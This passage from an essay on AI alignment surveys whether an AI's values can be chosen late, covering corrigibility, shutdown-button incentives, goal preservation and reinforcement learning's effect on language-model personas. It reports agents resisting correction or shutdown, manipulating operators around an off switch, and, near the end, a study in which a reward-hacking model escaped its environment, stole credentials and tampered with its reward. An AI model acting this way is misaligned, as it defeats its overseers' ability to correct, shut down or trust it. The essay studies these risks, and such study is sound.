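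One reader of the plan made a different objection, that an agent judges any proposed change to its values by the values it already has. Someone who wants to protect the moon, but has mistaken a paper disc on the ceiling for it, will resist correction because the disc is easier to protect. The reader thought people do this constantly, for example when they avoid every argument and call it harmony. Byrnes accepted that an AI could fail in this way. He also noted that people's inborn rewards keep revising what they want, whereas his plan edits the AI's values once and then leaves them alone, which makes it "a very non-human plan".

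The method also limits which goals people can choose. Byrnes picked human flourishing partly because it is a single concept tied to situations that an AI could recognise. He also considered "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. But he had no idea what that would look like in practice, so he doubted that an AI could match plans against it. Helpfulness is difficult for a different reason. To find the activity that represents "I am being sincerely helpful", engineers would have to identify a time when the AI was sincere, and they couldn't tell that from its behaviour.

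Even this plan relies on human language, because Byrnes assumes the AI has heard a great deal of it. Otherwise the AI would have no reason to form a concept of human flourishing. Like Bengio's predictor, though, the AI could learn from language without learning to imitate it.

### Shard theory and the importance of upbringing

The plan aims to install one value cleanly. That would seem unusual under shard theory, an account of human values that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. Shard theory shares some of Byrnes's assumptions, including that the cortex learns largely from scratch and that inborn circuits supply rewards, but it gives more weight to the order of a person's experiences.

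Suppose a baby drinks juice and an inborn circuit rewards the sugar. The reward strengthens whatever the baby's brain was doing just before, such as noticing the juice and reaching for it. After many episodes, the baby has a bundle of tendencies that become active when juice is around and steer it towards the juice. Pope and Turner call such a bundle a shard. Other shards form around a parent's company or a favourite game, and the child's behaviour depends on which shards are active and how strong they are. The child ends up wanting juice and company rather than reward as such, and it may never learn to want some things that its reward circuits would have rewarded.

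On this account, it is normal for an agent's values to differ from its reward function, as in Byrnes's example of the person who refuses an addictive drug. An imperfect reward function might therefore still produce good values if the AI had the right experiences first. But choosing the reward function is only part of the choice. Two AIs with identical drives could come to value different things if their experiences differed, so someone would have to choose those experiences as well.

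*Two paths forward* gives upbringing a smaller role. A brain-like AI would never stop learning, so Byrnes suggests as a first approximation that designers should mostly forget about its childhood. He compares the AI to children who behave the way their parents like while they live at home, then move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better. In the long run, the AI's behaviour would depend on the real world, which designers can't control, and on its drives.

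He still thinks designers should pay attention to an AI's upbringing, because people from very different cultures have systematically different ideas of a good life, even as adults. An AI might also take irreversible actions before later experience had corrected it, or rewrite its own code to preserve its childhood desires.

The two accounts differ mainly in how quickly they expect later rewards to weaken early values. Brown and Young's maze agents kept favouring features of their first goal after training on a second, which fits shard theory. But those agents trained for a limited time in a very simple world, so the result is weak evidence about an AI that keeps learning for years. If early values fade, a committee that decides late could still change the AI's values by changing its drives or its surroundings, but if they persist, whoever raised the AI has already made much of the choice.

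Neither account supports the popular idea that a loving family would be enough. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees with great affection and sometimes had terrible results. Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that children become kind in response to kind parents because they have inborn machinery for doing so. An AI without that machinery wouldn't respond this way, and building it is the hard part.

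Byrnes thinks raising a brain-like AI in a loving family would probably work if the AI had the right drives, but the process would be slow. If the AI could learn a thousand times faster than a person, it could get through 20 years of experience in about a week. Thousands of hours of conversation at human speed would then take up most of its training time, and a company that insisted on those conversations would fall behind its rivals. He suggests the AI could learn mostly by watching people on video, which engineers can speed up.

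### A machine that copies the people around it

A brain-like AI could in principle learn without any human text, but research on songbirds suggests that its values could still depend on ours. Songbirds are born with a drive to copy, but they learn the song itself from a tutor. According to Marblestone, a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times, while its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song or strays further from it.

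Suppose engineers gave a household robot a similar drive, to become like the people it admires, and deliberately gave it no moral values. It would grow up with a family and probably pick up their manners, their jokes and their idea of what counts as cheating. Without noticing, the family would have set the values the engineers left open. Even without training on human text, the robot would be tied to human values almost as closely as a language model is.

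But the tie would work differently. A language model can write as anyone it has learned to predict, but the robot could learn to predict a bully without wanting to be like him, because people mostly imitate those they like or admire. Parents have little say over whom a teenager admires, but Byrnes thinks engineers might be able to set whom an AI admires directly, for example by labelling the people in its videos as admirable or not. Choosing the AI's values would then largely mean choosing its role models. Gabriel's questions about whose behaviour should go into the training data would apply to that choice too, and someone would have to answer them before the AI's education began.

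Rewarding an AI with admiration may also teach it the wrong thing. As with punishment for lying, the lesson is ambiguous, because the AI can win approval by seeming honest. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes adds that seeming honest is probably easier to learn than honesty, because how one comes across immediately affects how other people react.

Byrnes has more hope for values that start from something the AI enjoys for its own sake. Someone who loves the taste of wine tends to admire people who know about wine, and so comes to take pride in knowing about it too. Byrnes thinks a strong dislike of feeling confused can likewise turn into pride in being honest and clear with others. He explains his own scrupulous honesty this way, though he says he is still unsure how the mechanism works.

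If he is right, this complicates the idea of neutral learning. Engineers might give an AI a dislike of confusion only to make it learn faster, but combined with a drive for approval, that dislike could also affect whether the AI becomes honest.

### Choosing from the goals that engineers can install

By 2026 Byrnes had become much more pessimistic about the controlled route. In the same notes he says he doesn't know how to take a complicated goal described in ordinary language and make it the single-minded aim of a brain-like AI. He thinks designers can do this only with certain targets, such as simple or concrete concepts, things they can measure immediately, and people's feelings.

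He therefore asks both which motivations would be good for the world and which ones anybody could install. A goal has to pass three tests. Engineers must have some idea of how to give it to an AI, it must help protect the world from other, badly designed AIs, and it must sound reasonable enough for people to go along with it. Any goal that passes all three is a compromise between what people want and what is feasible.

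Byrnes's current favourite is an AI with the temperament of a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would study the dangers of advanced AI, tell people its conclusions even if they didn't want to hear them, and leave the decisions to them. He compares it with an AI that would deal with those dangers on its own, which would probably do more to prevent a disaster but would need a far more exact idea of what is good, because it would be shaping the future. An adviser can be somewhat wrong about what is good and still be useful. He tentatively prefers the adviser, partly because he has at least a vague idea of how to build one, although he says he hates the plan and expects it to fail.

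This is the weak claim of inseparability, and it doesn't depend on pretraining or human text. A committee choosing values for a brain-like AI would need to know which drives programmers could write and what values those drives tend to produce. Normally that would be a reason to wait, but Byrnes assumes that once one group has built a brain-like AGI, others will follow within two years at most and quite possibly within months. Most of the research on drives would therefore have to be done before the first brain-like AGI is built.

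## Whether the goal of a trained agent can be replaced

Byrnes's plan for attaching value to a learned concept depends on changing the goal of an agent that is already competent, which is the most demanding form of late supply. Engineers would need to find the old goal and replace it, and the agent would need to let them. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't guarantee the other. Programmers can rewrite a chess program whenever they like because it has no model of them, but a more capable agent might guard its goal even if the goal were technically easy to replace.

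### Retargeting the search

Some designs make the engineering easy. LeCun's planner has a separate cost function, and a forward-backward system takes its goal as a task vector. An ordinary agent trained by reward has no such part, at least by design. John Wentworth, who described the pointers problem, argues in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that training may produce one anyway. Breaking a problem into smaller ones is a useful technique, and an agent that does this needs a search process that accepts a new problem each time. If the agent has a general search process like this, the process has a slot for a goal, and engineers could use it:

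1. They find the agent's internal concept for the target they want, such as human values or the user's intention.
2. They find the search process.
3. They rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

The engineers would then set the goal directly instead of hoping that the agent inferred it from rewards. Wentworth points out that someone would still have to pick the right target, and he doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence. The method also assumes that the agent has a usable version of the concept. *The pointer resolution problem* objects that the agent's version may be very fuzzy.

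Wentworth's evidence for a general search process comes from people. Over a couple of years, one man he knows had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad in time for Christmas and moderate online debates. He worked out how to do all of this with the same brain, so something in it accepts new goals.

Commenters on the proposal doubted that trained networks work this way, because general search is slow. The chess program Stockfish combines search with many shortcuts that are useful only for winning. If its goal became to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its table of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a rough estimate of how far away any destination is. Both points seem right, and they suggest that an agent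 will be easier to retarget if it was trained on many different problems. One commenter added that a retargeted agent might still be much less efficient than unmodified agents, which would matter if they were competing.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test, which used one of the maze agents that learned to go to the corner where the cheese used to be. Langosco and colleagues had trained this agent, a network with 3.5 million weights, by RL alone.

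The researchers first watched the network in about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner diverged. It reached the cheese in 71% of them. Three measures of distance predicted with 82% accuracy whether it would. The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. So the network had at least two goals, rather than a single one that engineers could swap for another, and its surroundings affected which one it pursued. This fits shard theory, which the study's supervisor, Alex Turner, helped develop.

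The researchers then looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers laid out like a rough map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the numbers were high where the cheese was. To check whether the network used this information, they replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with the ones it produced for another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

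Finally, they tried to steer the network without retraining it, by changing one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage. When they raised the number for a chosen square in one of the 11 channels, the network often went to that square and ignored the real cheese. But the edit worked poorly for squares far from the usual route to the corner.

To measure how well they could steer the network, Mini and colleagues calculated the average probability that it would take each step on the direct path to the chosen square. In small mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the network would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 3% of the time, though it might still reach the square by a detour. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any edit, so the network probably also tracks cheese in ways the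 researchers hadn't found.

They also recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze, and then subtracted that difference while the network was running. This made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the difference didn't make it more likely to. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. These edits may therefore be closer to giving the network false information about where the cheese is than to giving it a new goal. Such false information can send the network to a particular square, but engineers can't use it to specify a goal that isn't a destination.

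### Plans without a goal slot

A network that steers towards cheese may not be searching. Better evidence of search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't undo a bad push. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a trained network contains a plan, which predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. The plan affects what the network does, and it gets longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The researchers also showed that training had encouraged the network to pace in circles at the start, which gives it more time to compute. They got the network to work on much larger puzzles than those it had trained on. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) continues this work by describing the mechanism a Sokoban network uses to plan.

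This supports half of Wentworth's premise, since a network can learn to plan without anyone building a planner into it. It doesn't show that the planning would work for another goal. The goal in larger puzzles is still to get the boxes onto the marked squares, and the network's shortcuts may all depend on that goal. A stronger test would be to make the same network plan to gather the boxes in a corner by editing only its internal activity.

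### Why an agent might resist

None of these networks could object to the edits, because they knew nothing about their own workings. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in 2008, argues that a more capable agent would try to keep its goal. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent chooses the actions that it expects to achieve the most of its goal.
2. It can foresee the effects of its actions, including changes to itself.
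3. If its goal changed, it would act differently from then on and would usually achieve less of its present goal.
4. It judges the change by its present goal.

The agent therefore expects a change of goal to turn out badly and will act to prevent it. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot whose owners want it to play checkers too. Switching from 100 games of chess a week to 50 games each of chess and checkers would be a loss of 50 games under its present goal, because the robot doesn't yet care about checkers.

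The argument requires the agent to be fairly consistent, which the maze network wasn't, but it doesn't require fear of death or attachment to the self. Omohundro thinks that agents able to improve themselves will become more consistent, because inconsistency is wasteful. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. His claim is plausible as a long-run tendency, but we can't use it to predict how consistent an agent will be when a committee finally wants to change its goal.

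An agent that normally resists changes to its goals might still accept some. It might adopt a desire for revenge, for instance, if letting others know about it would deter attacks. An agent facing destruction might accept a change that preserved some of its original goals. People could use this to bargain with an agent, but only while they could still destroy it.

### Which goal the agent uses to judge

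The fourth premise depends on how the engineers build the agent. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved an early version of Omohundro's conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict improvement. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) then compared three kinds of agent that can rewrite their own goals. Each goal is a utility function, which gives each outcome a score.

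Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns the highest score. What it does next depends on how it evaluates the future:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Foresees the effect on its own later actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Not necessarily | Types the command |
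| Ignorant | Its present goal | No | Is indifferent, and may change itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Yes | Leaves its goal alone |

The realistic agent predicts that it would stop trying to win if it were always satisfied, so the command is a bad move by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that such an agent makes only harmless changes to itself, even if it breaks ties at random.

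Intelligence doesn't automatically make an agent preserve its goal, but this doesn't help a committee much. A hedonistic agent is willing to change its goal, but it will prefer the goal that is easiest to satisfy over the one the committee has chosen. An ignorant agent is indifferent to being changed, but it might also wreck itself. Of the three, only the realistic agent reliably keeps working on its task, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it will resist if its designers discover a mistake in its goal and try to correct it.

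### Paying an agent to be indifferent

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford asked in *Corrigibility* (2015) whether an agent could be capable without having this reason to resist. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and makes any new agents it builds corrigible too.

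"Corrigibility" concentrates on the simplest correction, a shutdown button. An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but this can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose the agent expects to earn 10 points from its normal work. If shutting down earns it 2, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down earns it 20, it has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

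Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong developed, tries to make the two outcomes equally good. Let $U_N$ be the agent's normal utility function, $U_S$ one that rewards shutting down, and $a$ the action the agent takes before it learns whether anyone will press the button. The agent maximises $U_N$ if nobody presses it and $U_S + f(a)$ if someone does, where

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[\,U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,U_S \mid \text{pressed}, a\,]$$

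In the example with 10 points for work and 2 for shutting down, $f$ is 8, so the agent expects 10 either way. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will shut down when someone presses the button, and that it won't accept any loss in its normal work to make a press more or less likely.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the technique more generally, as a switch that changes which utility function an AI optimises. A committee would want this because engineers could build the agent with a temporary goal and a switch, and the committee could supply the permanent goal later.

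But indifference has two serious side effects. One is that the agent has no incentive to keep the shutdown button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and adding a response to the shutdown signal would take an extra minute. It will leave the response out, because the compensation $f$ grows to cover any loss it would suffer in a shutdown.

The agent also behaves as if the button will never be pressed, which leads to some strange plans. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, it expects 10, because the button can stay unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The arm can't affect the coin, but the agent builds it anyway. A more powerful agent might plan to do something destructive after any disappointment,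 so that people would shut it down.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different kind of reasoning might stop the agent from building the arm, but that its carelessness about the button would be harder to fix. They also considered penalizing deception and manipulation, but rejected this because the agent would still have a reason to look for forms of manipulation that the penalties didn't cover.

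### Stopping a learner without teaching it a lesson

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot counts these interruptions as part of the job, a box from outside is worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owners wanted it to favor the boxes outside.

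Their solution begins by changing how the interruption works. Instead of picking the robot up, the operator makes it follow a different policy for a while, such as driving itself inside. Whether the robot learns to avoid this depends on the learning rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of estimated action values $Q(s,a)$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

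$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state $s'$, even if the robot did something else. When an operator makes the robot turn back, Q-learning still values being outside as if the robot had been free to carry on. Sarsa uses the action the robot took, even if the operator forced it, so it learns a lower value for being outside. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by having it use an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

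"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa end up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt them again. The proof assumes a finite environment in which the agent keeps trying every action, so some interruptions have to fail at random during learning, though they can fail less and less often. The paper also proves a similar result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so even a very intelligent learner doesn't have to resist interruption. The paper says it is unclear whether the result extends to methods that adjust a policy directly, such as the one Langosco and colleagues used to train the maze network.

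An interrupted robot, however, keeps its old goal and pursues it again when the interruption ends. Safe interruptibility gives people time to install a new goal, but it doesn't make an agent that foresees the change willing to accept it.

### An agent that isn't sure what people want

Another approach is to give the agent an incentive to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person, but which has incomplete information about what that is. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

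Suppose the robot is considering a shortcut through the staff canteen. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the shortcut is worth 4 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −6, because people are eating there. Its options are worth

- acting at once: $0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times (-6) = 1$
- switching itself off: $0$
- waiting, if the person always decides correctly: $0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 0 = 2.8$

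Waiting is best because the person stops the robot only when the shortcut is a bad idea. The off switch protects the robot's goal, so the robot has no reason to disable it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the person is rational and the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

If the person decides wrongly with probability $e$, waiting is worth $2.8 - 4.6e$, which is better than acting at once as long as $e$ is below about 39%. If the robot learns more and becomes 99% sure that the shortcut is fine, acting at once is worth 3.9, and waiting is better only if the person is wrong less than about 1.5% of the time. The robot becomes less willing to defer as it becomes more confident, even if its confidence is unjustified.

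An AI is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a very capable AI might come to treat adults in much the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that an AI will defer to a person who isn't fully rational only if it is uncertain. Designers could make the AI permanently uncertain, but this would make it less useful, particularly if it had many actions to choose from.

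A robot's uncertainty also lets people correct only the part of its goal that it is uncertain about. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that is supposed to maximise people's inner satisfaction and has to learn what satisfies them. It would learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but if the programmers were horrified and tried to turn it off, it would resist. It is uncertain about how to satisfy people, but not about whether satisfaction is the right goal. The canteen robot is similarly certain that it should serve one particular person. If a committee later decided that it should serve everyone in the building, the robot would judge that change by how well it served that one person.

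### Deference as a first choice of values

A competent agent needs some goal even while people postpone choosing its final one. If it reasons as Omohundro describes, it will protect that goal unless the goal itself favours accepting correction. The first goal therefore has to be something like deference. Deference is itself a value, so someone must choose it and instil it before the agent is able to resist.

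That choice requires someone to decide whose corrections count, what the agent should do when two of those people disagree, and how much effort it should put into staying correctable. An agent that put protecting its off switch above everything else might use enormous resources checking it repeatedly. Someone also has to define "shut down". Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent in the middle of constructing a building should stop all its machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby.

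Training an agent to defer has the same problem as rewarding it for honesty. The agent may learn to defer only while people can enforce their decisions, and people might not notice this until the committee tried to replace the goal.

Supporters of deference can reply that choosing it is still a much smaller choice than choosing a complete morality. A utilitarian and a Kantian who disagree about what an AI should finally do can both want to be able to correct it. Deference may also be easier to instil. Wentworth guesses that an AI's internal language will express "user intention" more readily than "human values", and he wants a first target that fails gracefully if engineers get it slightly wrong. Deference might, since a roughly deferential agent could let people fix the remaining errors. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes an even narrower target, which is to give an AI the goal of being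 shut down, so that it would switch itself off if it ever escaped human control. The paper considers the objection that such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, and argues that the problem isn't very serious.

The reply is strong on morality, and it would make supplying values late much more realistic. It is weaker on whether small errors correct themselves, because the indifferent agent accepts shutdown perfectly but still lets the shutdown button stop working in everything it builds. Deference also seems uncontroversial mainly while nobody has said whom the AI should obey. If a parliament took five years to choose an AI's values, the AI would meanwhile defer to someone, most likely the company that built it. The parliament might well want a say in who that was before the five years began.

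## Systems that combine human text with reinforcement learning

Most of the agents described so far learned without human text, but the most likely route to very capable AI combines human text with RL. Developers pretrain a network on text and then train it by RL, a stage they scaled up substantially during 2025. If human text is what links choosing an AI's values to instilling them, that link should weaken as RL accounts for more of the training.

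### How text becomes behaviour

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes explains why text should matter so much. When the next word in a pretraining document is "sorry", training makes the network more likely to produce "sorry" in that context. Training thus turns a record of what somebody did directly into a tendency to do the same. People don't learn this way. Someone who hears a colleague apologise gets better at predicting her apologies, but will apologise only if they want to.

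Byrnes illustrates the difference with a woman who has no social instincts and watches a man queue for ice cream. She learns that he wants ice cream, that queueing gets it and that nobody minds. She will join the queue if she already likes ice cream, but seeing him queue doesn't make it seem like the right thing to do. An agent trained purely by reward would treat everything people do as information that might help it get what it already wants.

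To show how much of a language model's competence comes from imitation, Byrnes invents some probabilities that a model will produce a correct proof of a difficult theorem:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof (invented) |
|---|---|
| Random weights | $10^{-50}$ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After RL on human or AI judgements | 1% |
| After RL with verifiable rewards | 30% |

Verifiable rewards are ones a program can compute, such as by checking the answer to a maths problem or running tests on code. On these figures, pretraining multiplies the chance by $10^{47}$, or about 156 doublings, and everything afterwards multiplies it by 300, or about 8 doublings. Pretraining therefore accounts for 95% of the doublings, a little less than the 99% of the credit that Byrnes gives it.

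But doublings measure competence, and choosing a character may take very few of them. Suppose a pretrained model is equally likely to continue a conversation as an honest adviser or as a flatterer. Training that raises the chance of the honest adviser from 50% to 99% less than doubles it, yet largely determines which character users meet. Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, makes a similar point in reply to Byrnes. He thinks pretraining turns observations only into *potential* behaviour and RL then selects which behaviour appears, so alignment depends mostly on RL. He adds that RL selects behaviour directly, with any goals only weakly implicit in it.

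Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, expects developers to be able to move gradually from language models to agents like MuZero, though he agrees that the two can be very different to align. He thinks a successful MuZero-like system would probably include a language model. Many safety methods would then carry over. If he is right, few people will have to choose between a system with human text and one without it, and how the system uses the text will matter more.

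### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

If RL can only select among things the pretrained model could already do, the tie to text won't loosen much however long the training lasts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt solves the problem within $k$ independent attempts with probability

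$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If the chance of success on each attempt is $p = 1\%$, a single attempt nearly always fails, but there is a 92% chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. Testing with many attempts therefore reveals abilities that a single attempt would miss.

The researchers compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics they used "zero RL", the method behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which starts RL directly from the pretrained model without first training it on example answers. (The name is a little misleading. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, whereas a model trained by zero RL has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.)

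The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a problem set called Minerva, the largest original model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. In a separate training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success with many attempts. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved in one benchmark and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25.

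They concluded that RL had made the models more reliable at reaching solutions they could already find, but had somewhat narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning did extend that range. They left open whether much more RL, or RL in which a model acts over many steps in an environment, would also extend it.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point to a likely cause. A common training method has the model write a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer against the group's average:

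$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\bar r$ is the average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the spread of the rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every answer to a problem is wrong, every reward equals the average and all the scores are zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem, even if it is only slightly too hard for the model.

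To fix this, they found such problems, gave the model 20 worked solutions from a teacher model, and then continued with RL. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the original models, whereas ordinary RL had lowered it by half a point. So the models got past their old limits only after training on new text from the teacher.

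Experiments on combining skills give better evidence that RL can create something new. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes one in which Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions, $f$ and $g$, but never showed them $f(g(x))$. RL then taught the models to combine the functions, and they could apply what they had learned in new settings. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses a puzzle in which a model has to reach a target number by arithmetic on a few given numbers. After RL, models could handle puzzles with more numbers than those in training and build expressions with a structure they had never seen.

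Such learning depends heavily on what a model learned in pretraining. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some had mastered every component skill but failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, found that RL adds real ability only on tasks at the edge of a model's competence, and only if pretraining has left room for improvement. According to *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), about 18,000 examples of the separate skills prepared a model for RL better than the same number of examples of the combined task.

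All of this concerns mathematics and puzzles, where a program can check for success. If the same holds for values, RL would build new dispositions out of pieces that human writers supplied. An agent could combine a salesman's charm with a burglar's patience, although hardly anyone in its training text had both. Qu reports a direct test of the link between pretraining text and the results of RL, in which Zhao and colleagues varied the mixture of pretraining data and found that RL then amplified different behaviours. Two laboratories that applied the same reward to models pretrained on different text would therefore get different agents.

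### Characters that training selects

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the idea that post-training mostly selects among characters, or personas, that the network can already imitate. Writing for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, they call the selected character the Assistant and argue that users mostly interact with it.

On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. In the simplest version,

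$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{example}) \propto P(\text{example} \mid \text{character}) \times P(\text{character})$$

Suppose the network assigns a 95% chance that the Assistant is a careful programmer and a 5% chance that it is a malicious one. A careful programmer writes insecure code without being asked 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so half the time. One example of such code raises the chance of malice from 5% to about 72%, which also makes everything else a malicious person might say more likely. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code made a model express murderous wishes.

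The account also explains how to prevent this broad misalignment. If the user in the example *asks* for insecure code, the chance of malice stays at 5%, because both programmers would supply it. When researchers kept the same insecure code but changed the prompts to request it, the trained models no longer became broadly misaligned. Developers can therefore separate some traits that would otherwise appear together, if they know what the examples imply.

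The networks' internal activity provides further support. Marks and colleagues describe features, or patterns of this activity, that respond when people in the pretraining text are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When researchers artificially strengthen one of these patterns, the Assistant behaves that way too. The network seems to use much the same patterns to recognise flattery in others and to produce it.

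Some of the choice of values therefore happens before post-training. Once a network learns that the Assistant is an AI, it draws on what people have written about AIs, including stories in which AIs turn on their makers. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, Tice and colleagues added descriptions of AIs to the pretraining text. The finished assistant behaved worse if the descriptions were of badly behaved AIs and better if they were of well-behaved ones.

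This matters for anyone who wants to give an AI deference first and choose its other values later. Few characters in fiction are comfortable with being switched off or rewritten. Marks and colleagues suggest writing new material that portrays a character who is, and including it in the training data. A laboratory that did this would have to commit to deference while still assembling the text, well before the model was competent.

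This account may be incomplete. In one test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a user's message in which the user tosses a coin to decide between a harmless probability exercise and a request to help poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads", which meant the harmless task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The version that had only gone through pretraining showed no such preference. A preference that developers had trained into the Assistant had affected what the model wrote for the user, so post-training must do more than pick a character.

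### What heavy reinforcement learning does to the character

Reinforcement learning (RL) from scratch can produce goal-directed behaviour with no persona behind it, as in Go programs. Marks and colleagues give two reasons why language models have so far turned out differently. Post-training may teach them little that is fundamentally new, and reusing an existing character is an easy way to do what post-training rewards. They expect the first reason to weaken as companies scale up RL. The second could weaken if developers train models for work unlike anything people do, such as running machinery in hundreds of factories at once. It seems to them that the persona account predicted behaviour about as well at the end of 2025 as at the beginning, but they offer no measurement.

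Byrnes expects the character to erode. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he divides a model's friendly behaviour into the sincere kind and the kind that would turn into betrayal given the chance. Pretraining produces much more of the first, because most kindness in human writing is sincere. RL on human judgements removes rude and incoherent behaviour but can't distinguish the two kinds, so it leaves their ratio unchanged. RL with verifiable rewards then favours whatever succeeds, including lying and cheating. He thinks developers give up some sincerity to gain competence, and that they can reduce the loss for a given gain but perhaps never eliminate it.

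One commenter objected that developers were already reducing the cheating. Anthropic had seen Claude 3.7 exploit flaws in its rewards and had made Claude 4 do so much less. Byrnes replied that this was the usual process of finding and fixing bugs, which doesn't help against models that wait to misbehave until correction is impossible.

More recently, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers don't prevent the cheating. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they used RL to train a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to exploit them, and its behaviour in other tests changed drastically. In simulated tests of hacking skill, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. In one simulation it went ahead even after describing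 the outside systems as real. Before this training, the model had never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward.

The model still appeared aligned in tests with no obvious grader, or where misbehaving wouldn't have raised its score. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand. Its written reasoning focused strongly on satisfying whoever was grading. RL seems to have added a goal to the model's existing character, and that goal controls its behavior whenever there is a score to win. Some researchers suspect that such a model keeps its good character and convinces itself that its developers want the bad action.

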